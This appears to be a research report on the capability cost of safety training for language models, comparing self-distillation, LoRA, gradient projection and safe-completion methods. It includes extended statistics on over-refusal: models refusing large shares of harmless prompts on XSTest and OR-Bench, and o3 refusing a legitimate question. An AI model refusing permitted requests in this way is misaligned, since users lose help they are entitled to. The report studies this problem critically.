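Their reasoning scores also depend on the length limit they set, which was 5,000 tokens for each model's reasoning and answer together. Xue and Mirzasoleiman allowed 32,768. Under the 5,000-token limit, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, while an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size scored 57.4. The reasoning model may often have reached the limit before it finished answering. If so, safety training that shortens a model's reasoning could raise its score and hide a loss in reasoning ability, and training that lengthens the reasoning could lower the score without any such loss.

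### Letting the model write its own refusals

*ThinkSafe* trains a model only on its own responses. The method puts an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. A separate classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest with the instruction removed, so it learns to refuse without being told to.

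In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that self-written examples still leave a problem, because they are fixed before training starts and the model's writing drifts away from them as training changes it. In their method, OPSA, the model being trained (the student) writes a new response to each prompt during training, without any special instruction. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) reads the same response, but with an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful or to help if it is harmless. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.

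The size of each correction depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum runs over every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives a 90% chance to a word that starts a refusal and 10% to "Sure", while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is about 1.15. If the two agree, the divergence is zero and training changes little at that point. Fu and colleagues average the divergence in both directions. In 500 responses to harmful prompts, they found the largest differences in the first ten tokens, where a model starts either to comply or to refuse. Ordinary SFT gives every token in the response equal weight.

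The teacher is useful only if its instruction makes its responses safe. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions with the help of another AI model and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response into a safe one. For Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction did this for 11% of harmful prompts, and the strictest of three they compared did it for 77.5%. The stricter instructions also produced safer students.

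The table shows average reasoning scores before and after each method. The two teams used different tests, so each "after" column is comparable only with the "before" column to its left.

| Model | Self-written examples: before | After | OPSA: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 43.97 | 51.72 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 64.39 | 71.42 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 77.18 | – | – |
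| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 78.42 | 84.04 | 86.58 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.77 | 57.30 | 61.23 | 60.94 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.18 | 69.61 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.68 | 67.57 | 73.00 | 71.76 |

No model lost more than a point when trained on examples it wrote itself, and some gained, perhaps because they also trained on harmless prompts. But safety after training varied widely. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time, while R1-Distill-1.5B still did so 74% of the time.

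Two coding tests raise the OPSA averages considerably. On mathematics and science alone, all five models scored lower after training, by 2.1 points on average and by 5.8 points for Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-8B's overall gain comes entirely from coding, where its score on one test rose by ten points. Fu and colleagues followed the SafeChain team's coding procedure, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect underrates original reasoning models, so the coding gains may be overstated.

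Fresh responses may also not be what makes OPSA work, because it differs from SFT in two ways. The student learns from its own current responses, and it learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of one written example. *ThinkSafe* offers a partial test on Qwen3-0.6B. A similar on-policy method averaged 45.7 on reasoning after 37.2 hours of training. A version that used fixed examples and matched the original model's full probabilities on harmless prompts averaged 45.5 and took 3.45 hours, including data generation. On that small model, a developer could keep nearly all of the benefit without on-policy training.

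### Does LoRA protect reasoning or teach less safety?

The published *ThinkSafe* results come from LoRA training. When Fu and colleagues reproduced the method as a baseline, they used full fine-tuning and reported that this made it stronger. This seems to contradict Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who found LoRA much better than full fine-tuning. The next table compares the two versions of *ThinkSafe*. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. The change in reasoning is the average change from each team's own starting scores on the three tests that both teams used (GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA).

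| Model | Harmful on HarmBench, LoRA | Harmful on HarmBench, full | Change in reasoning, LoRA | Change in reasoning, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.4% | 7.6% | −1.0 | −9.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.7% | 8.8% | −0.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 0.8% | +3.5 | −1.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.0% | 39.9% | +0.8 | −3.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 27.1% | 8.4% | −0.6 | −2.9 |

Full fine-tuning made every model safer than LoRA did, but it also reduced every model's reasoning more. LoRA's safety tax was probably low in these results partly because it taught the models little safety. The comparison is rough, because Fu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, while the LoRA study allowed 32,768.

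The LoRA recipes also differed from each other. Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied LoRA to the feed-forward part of each layer for ten passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and matched the safety of full fine-tuning. *ThinkSafe* applied it to part of the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier text, for three passes at 1 × 10⁻⁵. Fu and colleagues used that rate for full fine-tuning. If LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, the LoRA version in *ThinkSafe* was undertrained. A better-tuned version might have been safer but also lost more reasoning ability.

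LoRA does not guarantee a low tax either. *ThinkSafe* used LoRA to train Qwen3-1.7B on refusals written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, and the model's reasoning score still fell by 22.6 points. When Qwen3-4B was trained on its own refusals with the reasoning removed, its average fell from 77.2 to 57.8. So the content of the training examples can badly damage reasoning even when LoRA limits the change to the weights.

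Unfamiliar wording doesn't always hurt reasoning, though. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1's examples had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of 7.35, against 1.55 for examples the model wrote itself. Yet the model scored 65.0 on reasoning after training on STAR-1 and 64.4 after training on its own examples.

### Practising reasoning during safety training

In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues mostly replace imitation with reinforcement learning. After a short round of SFT on 100 prompts, the model generates its own responses to harmful requests and GPT-4o grades them. A response scores well if its reasoning recognises the harmful intent and agrees with the answer, it contains nothing harmful, and its refusal includes useful advice. The same training steps also train the model on reasoning, and gradient projection removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with that training.

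Average safety scores rose from 31.0 to 82.7 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 44.0 to 92.8 for the 7-billion model and from 65.8 to 94.3 for the 14-billion model, while average capability fell by at most 0.7 points. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

SAVeR² raised the 7-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7% on three sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, the rate fell to 22.3%, and the model became slightly less resistant to harmful requests. The safety scores in their main results match those of the version trained without these added prompts, so the 0.7-point tax appears to have been measured on a model that refused nearly half of the harmless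 test prompts.

### How much of the original loss came back

Xie and colleagues also returned to s1.1-32B, using the DirectRefusal dataset and Huang and colleagues' settings. The model averaged 68.4 on four reasoning tests before safety training, 47.0 after ordinary SFT and 60.1 after SFT with rewritten examples. Rewriting recovered 61% of the loss and left a tax of 8.3 points. GSM8K regained 84% of its loss, but GPQA regained less than half. Safety was somewhat weaker with rewriting than with ordinary SFT. The average rate of safe responses was 93.9% instead of 97.0%, and the rate on jailbreaks was 82.0% instead of 91.6%.

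Xie and colleagues found a smaller loss than Huang and colleagues even before changing the recipe. Their ordinary SFT version scored 74.4 on MATH-500, while Huang and colleagues' version scored 48.8 with the same model, dataset and stated settings. The two GPQA scores were almost identical. A difference in how the teams ran or marked the mathematics test may explain the gap. If so, more than half of the original 43-point loss on MATH-500 came from the testing.

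Xie and colleagues trained a version of s1.1-7B to be safer without lowering its reasoning average. They combined rewritten examples with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory. The model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time, and its reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2. With ordinary examples, QLoRA left the model's safety average unchanged at 38.3%. However, the learning rate was a fifth of the one that worked for Xue and Mirzasoleiman with LoRA, so the ordinary version may just have needed a higher rate. The result is strong evidence that this model could refuse harmful requests without losing reasoning ability, but it only weakly supports the need for rewritten examples.

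The smallest models have recovered the least. Even with OPSA, Qwen3-0.6B lost 5.8 points in mathematics and science and still gave harmful answers to 15% of harmful prompts. Larger models kept more of their reasoning ability, but many refused more harmless questions. With OPSA, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers only 3.9% of the time and its average reasoning score rose slightly, but it refused 21% of the harmless prompts in one test, up from none.

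## Which capability costs remain after careful tuning?

The best reason to think that part of the safety tax is real is that people with harmful and harmless aims can send identical prompts. If a chemistry student and a would-be poisoner ask exactly the same question about a toxic gas, a model given only the text must treat them alike, so it either helps the poisoner or fails the student. No change of dataset or learning rate will let it tell them apart. Tuning can only remove other losses, such as mathematical ability that a model loses while it learns to refuse.

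### Conflicts in the training data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a developer who has a safe model and wants to fine-tune it for a new task. The developer trains on task examples and safety examples together, and a number λ sets how heavily safety counts. The capability loss is the model's extra prediction error on the task examples, compared with the lowest error possible. Chen and colleagues prove that:

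capability loss ≤ λ × Σ q(x) × D(safety answers ‖ task answers)

The sum runs over the prompts x that occur in both datasets. The share of safety examples with prompt x is q(x), and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two datasets' answers to x. Suppose 2% of the safety examples share a prompt with the task data, D is 3 for each shared prompt, and λ is 1. The loss is then at most 0.06. If the datasets share no prompts, the loss is zero.

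The theorem puts a ceiling on the loss, which doesn't prove that any loss must occur. But the training objective implies a loss wherever the two datasets disagree. For example, if a prompt is equally common in both, and the task examples always answer it while the safety examples always refuse, the best solution is to answer half the time when λ is 1 and a quarter of the time when λ is 3.

The proof also assumes that the model can learn any combination of answers the two datasets require. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so refusal training can damage mathematical ability even when none of the harmful prompts is a mathematics problem. The theorem therefore covers conflicts between goals but not this interference between skills.

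Chen and colleagues also analyse the case where a developer has no safety data and instead keeps the new weights close to the safe model's. If the safety error changes smoothly with the weights, staying close limits the damage to safety. In their experiments, this method preserved the original training well, but the model learned the new task less well than it did when the datasets were mixed.

The experiments with mixed datasets fit the theory. The model lost the least capability when it learned to edit code, which shares few prompts with the "safety" data, and lost more when it learned from general instructions similar to that data. However, the "safety" data was Orca, a general collection of summarising and reasoning tasks, so the experiments test competition between datasets and involve no refusals.

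### Conflicts inside the model

In Young's geometric theory, the conflict depends on the angle α between the safety direction and a capability direction. Training can move the model's internal activity by a distance of at most B. If C is the change in capability, the largest possible gain in safety is:

safety gain = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

We can picture this on a flat map where safety points due east and capability points 120° away from it, towards the north-west. The model can move 10 units.

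- If it moves 10 units due east, it gains 10 units of safety and loses 5 of capability.
- If it moves 8.66 units east and 5 north, it gains 8.66 units of safety and its capability stays the same.

Giving up 1.34 units of safety therefore avoids losing 5 units of capability. A developer who only tried moving due east would report a safety tax of 5, although most of the safety was available without losing any capability. At 150°, the same developer would lose 8.66 units of capability, and only 5 units of safety would be available without a loss.

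Under the formula, safety and capability rise together at an angle of zero, which Young describes as the worst case, where each gain in safety brings about an equal loss of capability. The two conflict only when the angle is above 90°, and below 90° the tax can be negative. Young's "tax rate" is the square of cos α, which is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, so the rate alone doesn't show whether capability falls or rises.

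With many capabilities, Young splits the tax rate into two parts. One part comes from crowding. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap slightly by chance. In a model with d dimensions, m unrelated capabilities add about m/d to the rate. A hundred capabilities add 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. The other part is irreducible because the tasks are related. If safety and chemistry have an overlap of 0.3, that overlap adds 0.09 to the rate at any model size. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink as models grow, and the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing to level off.

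The crowding estimate assumes that unrelated features point in random directions, and the benefit of size disappears if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The analysis applies only to small changes and average inputs. Young thinks safety against determined attackers probably reduces capability more.

### Ordinary chat models

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests several ways of limiting the tax on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The researchers trained it on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini. In the table, higher scores are better. StrongReject here measures resistance to two kinds of jailbreak, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

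| Version | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| Plain SFT | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 0.8 |
| LoRA | 95.5 | 51.4 | 71.5 | 0.7 |
| SFT with general data | 70.4 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 3.5 |
| SFT with gradient projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 3.6 |

Plain SFT lowered the IFEval score by 7 points, and LoRA lowered it by nearly 13. Mixing in 10,000 general examples restored the SimpleQA score but eliminated 44% of the safety gain, and it lowered the IFEval and MMLU scores more than plain SFT did.

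Gradient projection worked best overall. At each step of ordinary training, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights. The researchers also computed gradients for 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, then removed from each safety gradient the part that lay along those directions:

new gradient = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient, and the columns of U are the protected directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors. If the safety gradient points 3 units east and 4 north, and east is protected, the model moves only north. The protection holds only for small steps and only for the chosen examples. It also goes out of date as the weights change, so the researchers recomputed U every 30 steps. When they computed it only once, the IFEval score was 58.0, barely better than with plain SFT.

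Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixed data. With projection, the model lost 1.3 points on IFEval, or seven of the test's 541 prompts, which could easily be chance. But it was also slightly less safe than after plain SFT, and its score on AdvGLUE, which tests understanding of deliberately altered sentences, fell from 77.6 to 69.7. The score after plain SFT was 69.5, so projection recovered hardly any of that loss.

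Llama3.1-8B-Instruct had a larger remaining safety tax. Its IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 57.1 with plain SFT and to 60.3 with projection. The remaining 7-point loss is more than two standard errors if the errors are independent. Such losses are not visible in the 39% average gain the study reports for Qwen after SFT with projection, because that figure averages percentage changes over ten tests and two-thirds of it comes from one refusal test.

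The researchers also trained smaller Qwen models, which provide a rough test of Young's prediction about size. Plain SFT lowered IFEval scores by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. The tax didn't shrink steadily as models grew, but these figures include any damage from the training recipe, so they don't show whether the underlying conflict shrinks.

### Were the alternatives weak baselines too?

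The researchers ran LoRA at a single learning rate, 10⁻⁴, taken from its official implementation. The only other rate they list, 10⁻⁶, is a hundred times lower, whereas Thinking Machines found that a tenfold gap worked best. Too high a rate would explain why LoRA produced both the safest model and the one that followed instructions worst.

Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 studies of LoRA methods presented results at one fixed learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows the effect of learning rate on a safety task in which models classify prompts. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning was inconclusive at the original rates. With a better rate for each, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, close enough to count as equivalent. LoRA's score had risen by 1.9 points, and its results varied much less from run to run.

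The mixed-data version may also be a weak baseline. The researchers tried only one mixture. It had equal numbers of safety and general examples, but the general examples were much longer and made up about 84% of the text. A smaller share of general text might have preserved more safety. The general answers may also have been worse than those Qwen could already write, which would explain why adding them reduced its ability to follow instructions.

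The researchers gave projection more attention, varying how many examples it used, how often they recomputed U and which skills they protected. Lucky settings don't explain its whole advantage, though. The IFEval score stayed between 61.7 and 63.2 with 50 to 200 examples per skill, and it reached 60.6 even when they protected only school mathematics. The study reports no error bars, and the researchers leave stronger baselines with equal computing budgets to future work.

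### Why did LoRA do better elsewhere?

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about LoRA with the same Qwen model. They trained the model on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. The attack success rate fell from 40% to 8% on one test and from 37% to under 1% on another, while most capability scores barely changed. The table compares the two LoRA experiments.

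| | 10,000 refusals | 4,000 safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| MMLU | 73.5 → 71.5 | 70.4 → 69.5 |
| IFEval | 64.3 → 51.4 | Not tested |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 → 0.7 | Not tested |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | Not tested | 7.65 → 7.64 |
| MATH-500 | Not tested | 71.2 → 70.2 |

Both teams used the same model, so the difference in their results can't come from that. Some of it comes from the choice of tests. Both teams found a small loss on MMLU, the only capability test they had in common, and the large losses are on tests that Mou and colleagues didn't run.

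The amount of data is a less likely cause. With full fine-tuning, the smaller dataset lowered MMLU by 3.2 points and the larger one by 1.5. The content of the examples could still matter, because 10,000 plain refusals may teach a model to ignore instructions more than varied safe responses do.

The learning rate is the setting most likely responsible. Mou and colleagues chose theirs after finding that a high learning rate destroyed existing skills in full fine-tuning and a low one slowed learning in LoRA. Training on the 10,000 refusals with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and measuring IFEval would test this directly, but neither team reports doing so.

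LoRA didn't remove the safety tax in every model Mou and colleagues tried. Mistral-7B's score fell from 56.8 to 53.4 on MMLU and from 6.55 to 6.20 on MT-Bench. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 19 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Models trained on safety data with LoRA were also easier to attack than those trained with full fine-tuning, as was true of some of the reasoning models.

### Does safety have its own place in the model?

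Mou and colleagues attribute their results to LoRA encoding safety in directions nearly at right angles to those the model already uses. The similarity between the main directions of each training change and those of the original weights was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so a low similarity may only mean that LoRA avoided the most prominent directions. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA also altered the model's internal activity less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, which is better evidence that the change was selective.

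In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no such separation between safety and capability in five open models. They identified the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along those directions. This made the models less harmful, but it worsened their mathematics more than removing random directions did. In other experiments, harmful and helpful prompts produced overlapping internal activity.

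These experiments remove harmful training rather than add refusals, and they test only separation along linear directions. Still, they suggest that developers may not always find a part of the model where they can change safety without affecting anything else.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, nevertheless came close to avoiding the tax. Their reinforcement learning method projects weight updates so that they barely change the model's internal responses to 1,000 general examples. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, went from 74.8 to 75.1. An earlier method, W-DOOR, reached the same HarmBench rate but cut the MATH score to 37.2, a tax of about 38 points.

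Llama3-8B lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which tests responses to general instructions, and no more than about a point on the other capability tests. As Niu and colleagues raised the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, capability improved and safety weakened. This shows a limit of their method but doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable, because some of the extra protected directions may have mattered little for capability.

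### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue that safety training can make a model more capable, and their main example is RLHF. GPT-4 after RLHF is safer and more useful than the raw model, which only continues text. Developers adopted RLHF largely because people prefer the results.

Critics reply that this comparison combines two kinds of training, because raters reward both clear, helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Suppose a raw model scores 40 for usefulness, a version trained only to be helpful scores 78, and a version trained to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests scores 75. The safety tax is −35 points when measured against the raw model. Adding refusals lowers the score by 3 points, which is the tax when measured against the version trained only to be helpful.

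Niu and colleagues ran a version of this control. They trained two copies of Llama3-8B on the same dataset, one to prefer the more helpful answers and the other to prefer the safer ones. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

| Version | HarmBench, harmful answers | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
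| Original model | 7.5% | 75.4 | 63.8 | 96.2 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 57.3% | 60.0 | 60.5 | 91.6 |
| Trained for safety | 5.7% | 62.6 | 57.8 | 93.6 |

On GSM8K, the safety-trained model scored 12.9 points lower than the original model but 2.6 points higher than a model trained for helpfulness on the same dataset. Most of the apparent safety tax on that test therefore came from further training on this dataset, whatever the goal. On MMLU, though, the safety-trained model scored 2.7 points lower than the helpfulness-trained one.

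The tax can still be negative. In Young's geometry, this happens whenever safety and a capability point in similar directions. An agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it might avoid both harm and ordinary mistakes. But if it would have thought through the practical consequences anyway, the added ethical check takes a little more time, which is a small positive tax.

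### Lost ability and withheld help

A lower score can mean that a model has lost knowledge or that it declines to answer. Mou and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on safety data alone lowered Llama3.1-8B's MMLU score from 54.5 to 9.3. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the drop. Mou and colleagues also found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions, and they counted an answer only if it began with the right option. Adding general examples to the training data raised the score to 63.4, above the original, which suggests that the test partly measured whether the model used the right format.

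SimpleQA may have a similar problem. After training on 10,000 refusals, a model might decline factual questions it could have answered. Researchers can check for this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly before safety training and 68 afterwards. Of the 12 it no longer gets right, seven ask how to make toxic gases, and the model refuses them as its developers intended. It also refuses three harmless questions and answers two incorrectly. The measured safety tax is 12 points, but only two come from lost knowledge. Better training might recover those two and the three mistaken refusals. A developer could recover the seven intended refusals only by changing the policy or finding out more about who is asking.

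Even intended refusals can withhold useful help, such as when a legitimate researcher needs one of the seven answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people need the answer and how much harm it could do, neither of which a benchmark score measures.

### Costs of training and costs of use

Gradient projection added 67 minutes to a training run on eight GPUs, or about nine GPU-hours. Spread over a million questions, that is about 0.03 seconds of GPU time per question. Developers can usually spare far more compute than this to recover a few points of capability. LoRA needn't slow the finished model either, because developers can merge its small addition into the original weights, as Lee and colleagues note.

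Other safeguards add computation every time someone uses the model. If a model writes 200 tokens of safety reasoning before a 400-token answer, it generates 50% more text, and its users wait longer. Running a separate filter also takes computation. Tuning might shorten the reasoning or shrink the filter, but some of the extra computation will remain if the check has to run for each request.

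## How much helpfulness does refusal training cost, and compared with what?

Refusal training usually teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer in full and those it should refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a failure of this approach in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They asked o3 what current, battery and length of wire would ignite a firework compound from 25 metres, and it gave full instructions. When they asked for the same information with slightly more suspicious wording, it replied only that it couldn't help. The full answer could help a bomb-maker, and the refusal was useless to someone preparing a legal firework display.

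Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, replaced this rule with safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful response that the company's content policy allows. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each response for safety (s) and another scores it for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = h × s

In an invented example, full instructions for igniting the compound might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A response that withholds the figures, explains why, and tells the user which regulations and data sheets to consult might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Refusal training rewards the model for refusing when it should, so it would reward the last two responses equally.

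### The training method and the product

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in a controlled experiment and in OpenAI's products. For the experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with each method, and kept the architecture, pretraining text and amount of safety training the same. For the products, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so only the controlled experiment isolates the effect of the training method.

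OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for the public, mentions both comparisons but shows charts only for the one between products, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. It calls this a "fair comparison". Both models reason before they answer, but the charts don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 being a better model.

For each comparison, three to five people judged each pair of responses without seeing OpenAI's policy. The researchers had drawn the prompts, which were about illegal behaviour, at random from ChatGPT traffic. The helpfulness figures in the table leave out ties.

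| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rated the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The safe-completion model led by 23 points on helpfulness in the controlled experiment, and GPT-5 Thinking led o3 by 24. The change in training method could therefore explain most of GPT-5 Thinking's lead on these prompts, although the two comparisons started from different models.

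The two comparisons differ more on safety. An AI grader scored responses to about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (which have both innocent and harmful uses) and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts but left it about the same on malicious ones. It slightly lowered safety on malicious requests about illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly mild. Crediting the training method with the whole product gain on malicious prompts would therefore overstate its effect, because GPT-5 also had other improvements.

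Safe-completion training raised helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious prompts. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, it raised helpfulness by about half a point with no loss of safety. The scale partly explains why the largest gain came on malicious prompts. A flat refusal scores 1 by definition and a response that offers only safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by replacing "I can't help" with a warning. The helpfulness averages also exclude unsafe responses, so the two averages cover different sets of responses.

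OpenAI had also changed its policy on illegal activity. The new policy allows general information, such as an overview of well-known methods of car theft, but forbids responses that would make a crime materially easier. If the refusal-trained model learned the older policy, part of the gain in helpfulness came from being allowed to say more. The human reviews are some evidence that this did not reduce safety, because the reviewers applied their own standards and still rated the safe-completion model slightly safer.

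Neither comparison includes a model without safety training, so neither measures the total helpfulness lost in making a model safe. But the controlled experiment shows that some of the helpfulness lost through refusal training could have been kept. Another method gave more helpful responses at about the same level of safety, which makes the refusal-trained model a weak safe baseline.

### Harmless prompts that models refuse

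Over-refusal tests measure a narrower loss of helpfulness. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts written by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Each uses vocabulary similar to that of a dangerous prompt, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" or a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

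The over-refusal rate depends on whether partial refusals count. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. It partly refused another 22%, often by objecting to a phrase such as "killing time" and then answering the question. Counting both raises the rate to 60%.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the mix of prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Without prompts of that type, GPT-4's rate would have been near 1%, and with more of them it would have been much higher. Few real users ask such questions, so an XSTest score is a poor estimate of how often a model refuses requests in practice.

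By 2024, leading models answered nearly all of XSTest. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used AI models to build *OR-Bench*, a larger and harder test. One model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five milder versions. Three others (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) rated the milder versions, and the 80,000 that most of them rated safe became the test. Cui and colleagues then selected about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

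Selecting prompts in this way raises the scores of the models that did the selecting. Imagine six models that each refuse a random 10% of harmless prompts. If K is the number of models that refuse a prompt, and the test keeps only prompts where K is at least 3, each model's expected refusal rate on the test is:

expected rate = E[K given K ≥ 3] / 6 ≈ 3.08 / 6 ≈ 51%

An equally cautious seventh model that played no part in the selection would still refuse 10%. Real models tend to refuse the same prompts, so the gap would be smaller. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the selection amplifies their results and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset.

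The selection also complicates comparisons over time. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard subset, and its successor Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44%. Anthropic also reported fewer mistaken refusals in the newer model, so some of the improvement is real. But if Claude 3 Opus helped select the prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not, the gap between their refusal rates overstates the improvement.

### Disputed labels

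Some prompts in OR-Bench may not be harmless. One asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area "safely and legally" for a demonstration, and a cautious human assistant might well hesitate over it. When Cui and colleagues checked the AI judges against human labels, the judges had accepted 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Assuming that 10% of the prompts were harmful before screening, they estimated the share of harmful prompts among those that passed:

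(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 1.8%

That is a low error rate for the full set, but 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so selecting prompts that models refuse will tend to pick up the mislabelled ones. If a tenth of those 1,440 prompts reached the hard subset, they would make up about a seventh of it, and the test would count each correct refusal of them as a mistake.

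The check was small and not fully independent. Cui and colleagues say they labelled 100 prompts by majority vote among three hired workers, one of the researchers and the group of AI judges, so the AI judges helped set the standard for their own accuracy. The researchers also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it because it was too conservative. If Claude had a reasonable objection to a prompt, its refusal of that prompt still counts against it.

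With those reservations, OR-Bench is useful for comparing models at similar levels of safety. It includes about 600 harmful prompts, and the table shows how often each model answered them.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts (hard subset) | Answered harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 50.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0% | 3.0% |
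| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% |

Across all 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the first four models in the table answered harmful prompts at nearly the same rate while their over-refusal rates differed by up to 49 points. Most of the over-refusal in a model such as Gemma 2 was therefore probably avoidable at its level of safety, even with 2024 methods. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the judges, which may have helped its score, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was also a judge and refused 88% of the hard subset. These models are now old, and their scores don't show how often current assistants refuse.

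### One model with different safety prompts

Developers can also make a model more cautious with a system prompt, a set of instructions given to it before the conversation starts. The model has the same weights with or without the prompt, just as Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Meta stopped recommending that prompt after an early version of Röttger and colleagues' work and other criticism drew attention to the refusals.

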